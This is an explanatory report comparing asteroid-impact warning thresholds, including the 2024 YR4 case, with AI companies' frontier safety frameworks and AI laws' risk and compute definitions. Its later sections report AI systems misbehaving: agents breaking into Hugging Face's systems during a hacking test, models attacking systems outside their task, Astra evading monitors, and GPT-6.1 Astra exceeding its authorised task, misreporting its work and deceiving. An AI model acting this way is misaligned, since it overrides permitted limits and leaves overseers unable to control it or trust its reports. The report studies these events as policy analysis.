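IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) gives the reasons. The groups chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late, and because they thought governments and individuals could understand it. They also wanted an occasional alert to show that the network was working. At 10%, astronomers would map the band of Earth's surface where the asteroid might land, so that towns along it could start to plan. The 20-metre minimum reflects the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk,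 Russia, in 2013, which was about 18 metres across and injured more than 1,500 people. Space missions have the longest horizon because, given enough time, a spacecraft can study an asteroid before anyone tries to move it.

Size is hard to measure because a small, shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. The rules therefore allow brightness to be used instead. For the 50-metre level, SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* assumes a dark surface that reflects only 3% of the light. This raises the size estimate, so any error is more likely to lead to unnecessary planning than to a missed threat.

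The numbers have not changed since the draft. SMPAG accepted them in February 2017 and put them in a final report in October 2018. *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists that work as "Completed and applied". The numbers remain recommendations, which no government has to follow.

### The case of 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile photographed an unknown asteroid two days after it passed Earth. The astronomer Larry Denneau reported it to the Minor Planet Center, whose software posted it for confirmation. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan found it again within hours, and the centre named it 2024 YR4 the same day. This chronology comes mostly from a NASA review, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025).

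The three orbit centres estimated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Most such estimates soon fall, but this one rose. On 31 December CNEOS alerted NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which handles asteroid threats for the US government. Davide Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at CNEOS, simulated what future observations might show and told Kelly Fast, the acting head of the NASA office, that there was a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%.

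That forecast let Fast prepare NASA's managers on 22 January, before the trigger level was reached. The centres still disagreed, with CNEOS putting the probability at 0.5% and ESA at 0.99%. The centres compared their data but kept their own methods, and on 27 January all three agreed that the asteroid had passed 1%.

The next evening, with approval from NASA's head of science, Fast notified the agency's leaders, the White House science office, the State Department, the Space Force and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). On 29 January the warning network sent SMPAG and the UN's space office its first formal notice outside an exercise, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The notice put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and identified a band of possible impact sites from the eastern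 Pacific to South Asia. It also stated that the probability could rise to a few tens of percent but would more likely fall. The UN office informed member states on 30 January.

SMPAG now had to decide whether to start planning missions. The estimated size range extended both above and below 50 metres, but the asteroid was about two magnitudes brighter than the brightness proxy required. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the group considered its trigger level and concluded it was too early for immediate action. It planned to decide by early May, when the asteroid would be too faint to follow, or sooner if the threat grew. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) decided to send further notices if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view.

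Bright moonlight stopped observations from 9 to 15 February (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). On 18 February CNEOS added two new positions, one each from telescopes in the Canary Islands and New Mexico, and its estimate of the impact probability reached 3.1%. ESA calculated 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. That evening a measurement from Arizona lowered the CNEOS estimate to 2.5%. Larger telescopes took over as the asteroid faded, and within three days their observations had lowered the probability below 1%. On 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear, with a probability of 0.004%.

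The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at about 60 metres across. Astronomers still gave it about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used the same telescope to rule that out in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. They also ruled out any impact with Earth for the next hundred years.

### What NASA's review found

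Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the NASA office, interviewed 36 specialists and examined 900 emails, along with briefings, chat messages and news reports. Fast and the office's former head commissioned his review, and many of the interviewees had taken part in the response. The review is therefore better evidence of what people did than of how well they did it.

The US administration changed on 20 January, a week before the asteroid's estimated chance of impact passed 1%. The new officials did not know the notification rules, and NASA had to work out whom to contact in other agencies. Borzych calls this a small challenge. The rules were already in a written NASA directive, so the staff did not have to persuade new superiors that a 1% chance deserved attention.

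Missed observations had a larger effect. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while it is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed this one until 29 December, but its operators did not learn in time that it might matter. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have reached it for a few more days, but Arecibo had collapsed in 2020. Farnocchia calculated that, within a week of discovery, Arecibo could have achieved the accuracy that other telescopes took months to reach. The estimated chance of impact might then never have passed 1%. Uncertainty about an asteroid's orbit can trigger an alarm, as can real danger, so better instruments would prevent some alarms.

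The review also found that much of the work depended on a few people. Very few specialists can do the orbit calculations, the Minor Planet Center cannot staff its operations around the clock, and the NASA office is small. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, Kathryn Kumamoto, who leads planetary defence work at a US nuclear laboratory, said that 2024 YR4 had displaced all the team's other work. Two new telescopes may increase discoveries tenfold. De Wit and colleagues expect follow-up observations to become the bottleneck, because small asteroids fade quickly and few telescopes can keep tracking them. More warnings might then stay unresolved for years.

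Borzych notes that exercises have usually begun planning a response at Torino level 1, which proved premature in practice, and recommends changing the exercises to match. SMPAG also waited after its own trigger level was reached. It met within two days of the notice, explained its decision publicly and set a date for another decision, which suggests that the wait was not decoupling. Waiting until early May would have used about three months of the nearly eight years available, but those months could have mattered. A NASA team later studied sending a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid in December 2025 and concluded that nobody could yet prepare one so quickly. If SMPAG intends 1% to trigger a meeting rather than planning, it should change its written rule so that governments know what to expect.

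### Cheap warnings and expensive decisions

The warnings worked partly because everyone used the same published measurements. When the centres disagreed, they could check individual position measurements, and they excluded some from observers who had used outdated star catalogues. Separate calculations also protected the system against one centre's mistakes or closure. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) also stresses collaboration between centres and prompt sharing of data.

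The first actions also took little effort. A 1% warning leads to emails, meetings and more telescope time, so the system can tolerate 99 false alarms in every 100 warnings. The senders and recipients of the notices were known in advance, and new observations showed within weeks whether the danger was real.

These advantages weaken above a 10% chance of impact. The rules do not assign anyone to start preparations on the ground, and no real asteroid has yet tested that level, since 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1%. No government has had to decide whether to deflect an asteroid or evacuate the people in its path. The Outer Space Institute observes that planetary defence has no clear decision-making structure, and that some choices belong to individual states while others need an international forum. SMPAG can only advise, and in October 2025 its action plan for a credible threat was still a draft and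 its study of nuclear devices was unfinished.

Deciding how to respond to 2024 YR4 would have been difficult. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, but Scientific American reports simulations in which one such push would take ten years to move a 90-metre asteroid clear of Earth. 2024 YR4's possible impact was only eight years away. No spacecraft already in flight was suitable for a closer look. Several impactors might have worked, though a hard blow could break the asteroid into dangerous pieces. A nuclear device would have been more powerful, but using one in space is illegal. Doing nothing might have been the best decision if the asteroid was going to land in an empty stretch of ocean.

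Politics would have complicated the decision further. The possible impact sites included Lagos and Mumbai but nowhere in the United States, which leads the world in planetary defence. Some specialists wondered whether the US government would have helped freely, demanded something in return or refused. Leviticus Lewis, who had worked on asteroid planning for FEMA, warned that threatened budget cuts at US agencies could weaken the response to a future asteroid.

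Planners are now rehearsing how to respond at the 10% level. At a meeting recorded in IAWN's *Summary* (2026), UN disaster specialists said that astronomers and emergency services needed a common language, and members suggested an exercise with an impact probability above 10% to involve emergency responders. In August 2026 the network issued a practice notice, IAWN's *Update on Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2026 PDC27* (2026), about an imaginary asteroid 80 to 85 metres across. In the scenario, the asteroid has a 19% chance of hitting Earth in July 2038, somewhere along a band that crosses North America and southern Europe, and nobody can observe it again until December. Officials can practise their roles at a conference in Montreal in May 2027. The exercise cannot show whether a real government would pay for a spacecraft, or move people from their homes, while the asteroid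 still had an 81% chance of missing.

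## Capability thresholds in AI companies

Astronomers can expect new observations to correct an alarm set off by a trigger level within weeks. AI companies have set trigger levels for something harder to observe, the ability of their own unreleased models to help cause a disaster. They publish these levels, called capability thresholds, in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most advanced models. Companies promise to add safeguards before going further if a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December.

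### From a biological attack to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps from a feared disaster to a decision about a product. It first defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. One common definition of a global catastrophe requires 10 million deaths, so the policy also covers far smaller disasters.

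OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can measure the capability and trace a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In biology, one such route begins with someone who has a basic technical background and wants to carry out an attack with a known disease agent, but lacks the skill to make it. A capable model might provide the help this person needs. OpenAI bases two thresholds on this scenario and on worse ones.

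| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A novice with basic relevant training | An expert, or nobody, because the model works alone |
| What becomes possible | Making a known biological threat | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Feared result | More frequent attacks by terrorists | An agent that could kill millions |
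| Required response | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI uses proxies to test for the High threshold because it cannot ask novices to build weapons. Specialists write questions about five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Some cover how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers also check whether the model can do practical tasks, such as ordering materials online. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that the model may have crossed the threshold. It treats any result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

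Suppose a new model passes that score. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work with human participants, or decide that the model has reached High. In that case, staff list the ways a malicious user could cause the harm and match each one with a safeguard. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for users who get past the refusals, and restrict some functions to vetted users. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it has to work.

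The panel then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

This procedure supplies most of what a bare risk estimate lacks, including a causal path, an indicator, a remedy and a responsible body, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but attaches no probability to "sufficiently", so two careful panels could read the same reports and reach opposite decisions while both following the policy.

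### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) describes its central principle as an "if-then" commitment to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Each set of safeguards corresponds to an AI Safety Level (ASL). In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to specify them once it understood more capable models. The scheme implied that if Anthropic's models required stronger safeguards than it had, the company would have to stop training more powerful models until those safeguards were in place.

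Anthropic hoped the policy would discipline its own staff and push competitors to adopt something similar. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments a reason to act. It expected that no company could implement the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and that governments would be helping by the time anyone needed those safeguards.

The company also keeps a public log of changes to the policy, where it reported in October 2024 that it had broken several of its own rules in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic prompting techniques that can raise a model's score, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. In the new version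 of the policy, it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing and noted that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence.

Such a log helps an investigator check for decoupling, but it also exposes a weakness of self-regulation. A company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule, and outsiders then have to decide whether the rule was badly drafted or just inconvenient to the company.

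A similar question arose on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic also put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that month. They include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them mainly at attackers with modest resources and expertise. It regards the work as the policy's clearest success, because the approaching threshold led staff to build better safeguards without placing an unmanageable burden on the company.

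Anthropic chose to apply these safeguards although it had not established that its models were dangerous enough to need them. It found that models would approach a threshold without clearly passing it, a range of results it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models came to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that correctly answers questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to a novice doing that work.

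The company acted on that caution because an unnecessary classifier is a modest expense, but its caution did little to persuade anyone else. A government considering costly rules for a whole industry, or a competitor deciding whether to delay a product, will want stronger evidence than a company's inability to rule out a risk.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

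Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, and on this result alone the models gave novices no useful help. But the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

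Whether these models crossed OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much assistance counts as "meaningful," and the framework gives no figure. Someone who would act only if AI tripled a novice's chances could conclude that the models fell short, but someone who would act on a 25% improvement could not tell, because the range includes both large improvements and worse performance with AI.

A larger trial would narrow the range, but so few people finished the whole sequence that it would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 640 participants, more than four times as many as took part. They would also need time. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about half a year after the trial ended, companies had already released stronger models. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a large laboratory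 trial that it supported. Waiting for better evidence is therefore less useful for AI researchers than for astronomers tracking an asteroid, because few people may still use the tested model by the time the evidence arrives.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

By early 2026 the ambiguity seen in biology also affected a threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised a few months earlier, without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold.

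Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic blamed a combination of three factors. Ambiguous tests had weakened the public case that its models were dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, and policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for a single company. On this last point, Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which described its strictest standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

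The new version lists the safeguards that Anthropic intends to adopt whatever its competitors do and, separately, a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also promises to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, which had not yet arisen when the policy took effect. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even when the policy did not require it.

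One argument against the rewrite is that a company makes conditional promises in advance because it expects to be under pressure later, when a powerful model is nearly ready and competitors are close behind. If it can withdraw a promise as that moment approaches, nobody else can plan around it. The change also makes Anthropic harder to hold to account, because outsiders could have checked whether it honored a duty to pause, but it cannot break a promise that only leaves it free to act.

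Defenders can answer that a promise nobody can keep gives false assurance, and that a careful company that stopped alone might leave the field to careless ones. This answer justifies dropping the security standard better than it justifies dropping the pause. Anthropic could not have met RAND's strictest standard however much it spent, but it could stop training at any time if it was willing to accept the consequences. Still, it made the change openly and explained it, which leaves outsiders better informed than if it had quietly adopted an easy version of ASL-4 and complied with that.

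Version 3.2 of the policy, in April, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match the feared scenario more closely. By then, the policy had changed three times in the three months since the rewrite.

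### OpenAI's Astra decisions

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest rule in its framework. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

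On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It introduced stricter security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

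This decision did follow from a written threshold, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. But the company paused only part of the work. The rule lets development resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the partial pause is consistent with the rule if the new controls counted as adequate. This also means that OpenAI was writing the standard when it needed to meet it. The company had not released the promised update by 18 August, when it still described changes to the framework as future work.

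That day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited both Astra's abilities and an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking skills, though Astra was not involved.

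OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The company had resumed the largest run on 28 August, after setting stricter security requirements for the training environment. OpenAI had thus given two reasons for the slowdown, and only one of them involved a written threshold. The framework's rule applied because Astra might be rated Critical. No capability threshold covered the response to the Hugging Face incident, so the company had to make a new judgement on that part of the decision.

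The pause also bears on Anthropic's argument about acting alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training while its main rival carried on and both companies were preparing to go public. Competition did not prevent this two-week pause, though it might still prevent a six-month one.

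By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence was much more direct than anything available in biology, because testers can find out in an afternoon whether an attack on a computer works, without recruiting novices. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while taking it Astra discovered and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, the model also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

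OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The framework allowed this if the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and the company presented several results to show that they did. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack systems outside its task in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

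OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported some unfavourable results. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The written rule determined which question OpenAI had to answer before release, but it set no limit on how many harmful requests a model may accept or how often it may escape a monitor, so OpenAI again had to rely on judgement.

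The next decision had less to do with capability thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was releasing models quickly, and Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) notes that two more, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, had come out the previous week. In IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explains that Astra fell short in staying within its authorised task and in telling users what work it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company had seen what it considered high levels of deception.

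A model can exceed its instructions or misreport its work without being more capable than its predecessor, so a test of capability alone would not have caught these faults. The 2025 framework does list reliable obedience to instructions and few signs of deception among the grounds for believing that a dangerous model is safe to release. OpenAI could have reasoned that a model as capable as Astra failed that part of the framework, but Jain's reported explanation doesn't mention it. The cancellation looks like a new judgement about how a model should behave.

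OpenAI was already trying to turn such judgements into rules. On the day of the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long relied on them. OpenAI now wanted documentation of this kind before any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models could continue, though it called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research and internal use as well as at release.

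OpenAI went on to release other models, including GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work that its *Safety* page lists under 5 November. IANS noted in September that the company had not said when, or whether, GPT-6.1 Astra could meet the safety requirements. Without a published limit, nobody outside the company can check how far short the model fell.

### An audit of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the written policies of 12 companies with established practice in safety-critical industries. It scores each policy on 65 criteria, which cover how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the policies on each criterion would score 52%, so even the highest-scoring company could improve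 considerably by copying the others.

Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would accept, specify a level of capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unidentified risks. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates why such a search matters, because the company found a serious fault that fell outside the capabilities it tracked.

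The percentages depend on the choice of criteria, and a mature industry such as aviation is a demanding standard for a young one. The audit also graded documents, so a company could score well and then ignore its policy. A company could also take precautions that its written thresholds don't call for. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, which no capability threshold in its framework covered.

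### Risk measured against a moving baseline

A company may also defend a release by arguing that it adds little to existing dangers. The result of this argument about marginal risk depends on the baseline, and OpenAI's framework uses more than one. To decide whether a model has reached High capability in biology, the company compares it with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can still meet the threshold when a competitor's model is just as helpful to novices.

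When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from models that other companies have released. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

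Such a clause makes some sense because, once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, one company's refusals protect few people and still obstruct doctors and researchers with legitimate questions. But small increases in risk add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and that each company may release a model if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the risk at the time. The first release raises the chance to 1.5%, and the next company, measuring from there, raises it to 2%. After six releases the chance is 4%, four times the original, even though every company has stayed within its limit. If they had all measured from the original 1%, the second release would have broken the limit.

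Suppose two models give attackers identical help, so that anyone who loses access to one can switch to the other. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its model alone would change nothing. Withdrawing both models would remove the danger, but neither company accounts for this because each takes the other's decision as given.

OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it can follow any one careless competitor. It would not prevent a gradual decline in protection if even less careful developers kept entering the market, since each arrival could justify another small adjustment. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by setting a total allowance for accidents caused by faulty systems and dividing it among the possible failures. Doing the same for AI would require someone to set a total for all developers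 and divide it among them, and no company has the authority to do that for its competitors.

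## Legal definitions and computing-power limits in AI law

Unlike an AI company, a legislature can set limits that competitors must follow. It first has to state which harms and companies its law covers, clearly enough that a company facing a penalty knows in advance what would break the rule and a court or regulator can tell afterwards whether the company broke it. "Existential risk" is a poor term for this purpose because nobody can prove in court that a model endangers humanity's long-term prospects. The 2022 American law on global catastrophic risk could define the term loosely because it gave duties to officials and did not threaten companies with fines.

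### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the state's next bill, SB 53, tried to put that advice into law. SB 53 passed in September 2025.

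*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

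A court can count victims and dollars, but California's thresholds for both are far below those that researchers use. The threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe is 200,000 times California's figure. Extinction would also meet California's definition, but the law imposes the same duties on a company whose model might cause it as on one whose model might injure 51 people. The law also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, so a judge would have to decide whether a chance of one in 1,000 is "material".

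Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition leaves out harm that accumulates across many. If a model helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would reach $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. On a plain reading, the definition also leaves out a cyberattack that a person directs throughout, even one that shuts down many hospitals, unless the model escapes someone's control. Falls in share prices don't count either. Nor does lawful activity by the federal government, so military use is largely not covered by the law.

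Another exclusion concerns marginal risk. A company need not count the danger from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose model. A company therefore cannot excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same advice. At least for information, this stops companies from justifying each new model by the risk of models already released.

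New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a different figure from California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The change gives companies a single definition for both states, but New York's law now has the same gaps as California's definition.

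The European Union's AI Act has no casualty figure. Its definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These risks must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. This definition can include election interference or the slow erosion of rights, which California's definition omits. But it excludes harms that weaker models cause just as easily, and it sets no threshold for a "significant" effect. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, without a number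 for either.

The EU's Code of Practice makes the term more specific. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the "risks of large-scale harm" that these companies must address: cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. The list does not specify how much risk is too much.

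### Computing power as a proxy for danger

All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to decide which models to cover. Lawmakers care about dangerous abilities, but a company can test for those only once it has built something to test, while it can calculate training compute from its plans. SB 53 requires state officials to review its definitions every year and lists what they should look for: a company should be able to tell before training whether the law applies to it, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Training compute does well on the first two, but outsiders can verify it only if the company discloses enough about the model.

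For language models, engineers commonly use an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

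Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and this one uses more than three times that amount. It uses about a third of the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York use the same figure. The company's model would therefore count as a systemic-risk model in Europe but not as a "frontier model" in either state. To reach 10^26 operations with a model of the same size, the company would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

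Both figures reflect the size of the leading models of 2023 more than any measurement of danger. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces the EU lawmakers' reasoning, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the EU was negotiating the law, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European limit. The American figure was higher than any model publicly known at the time had used, so it targeted the next generation of models. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leaders. Nobody could have calculated a best limit the way van Dantzig did for Dutch dikes, because no one knows how quickly danger rises with computing power.

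A compute limit applies to large models whether or not they are dangerous. In Europe, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the limit, using a procedure described in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. A compute limit also misses small models that are dangerous. Executive Order 14110 set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general limit, because a specialised model trained with far less computation might still help design a pathogen. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models and has no equivalent limit. According to the law's own findings, models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and the state may then need another law.

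Newer ways of improving models have further weakened the link between computing power and danger. Toh and Jain (2026), who propose rules for who may use which models in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that this link changes as algorithms become more efficient. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take less than 10^25 after four years, and a model with that ability could fall below both limits.

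Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. Training a 30-billion-parameter student model on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's limit, but the student may learn much of what its teacher can do. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, but does not mention the computation used to train the teacher. Even where the law counts every training operation, a short period of reinforcement learning on hacking problems may add far more danger than the same amount of computation used on general text. A finished model can also do more without further training when users let it reason for longer or connect it to other software.

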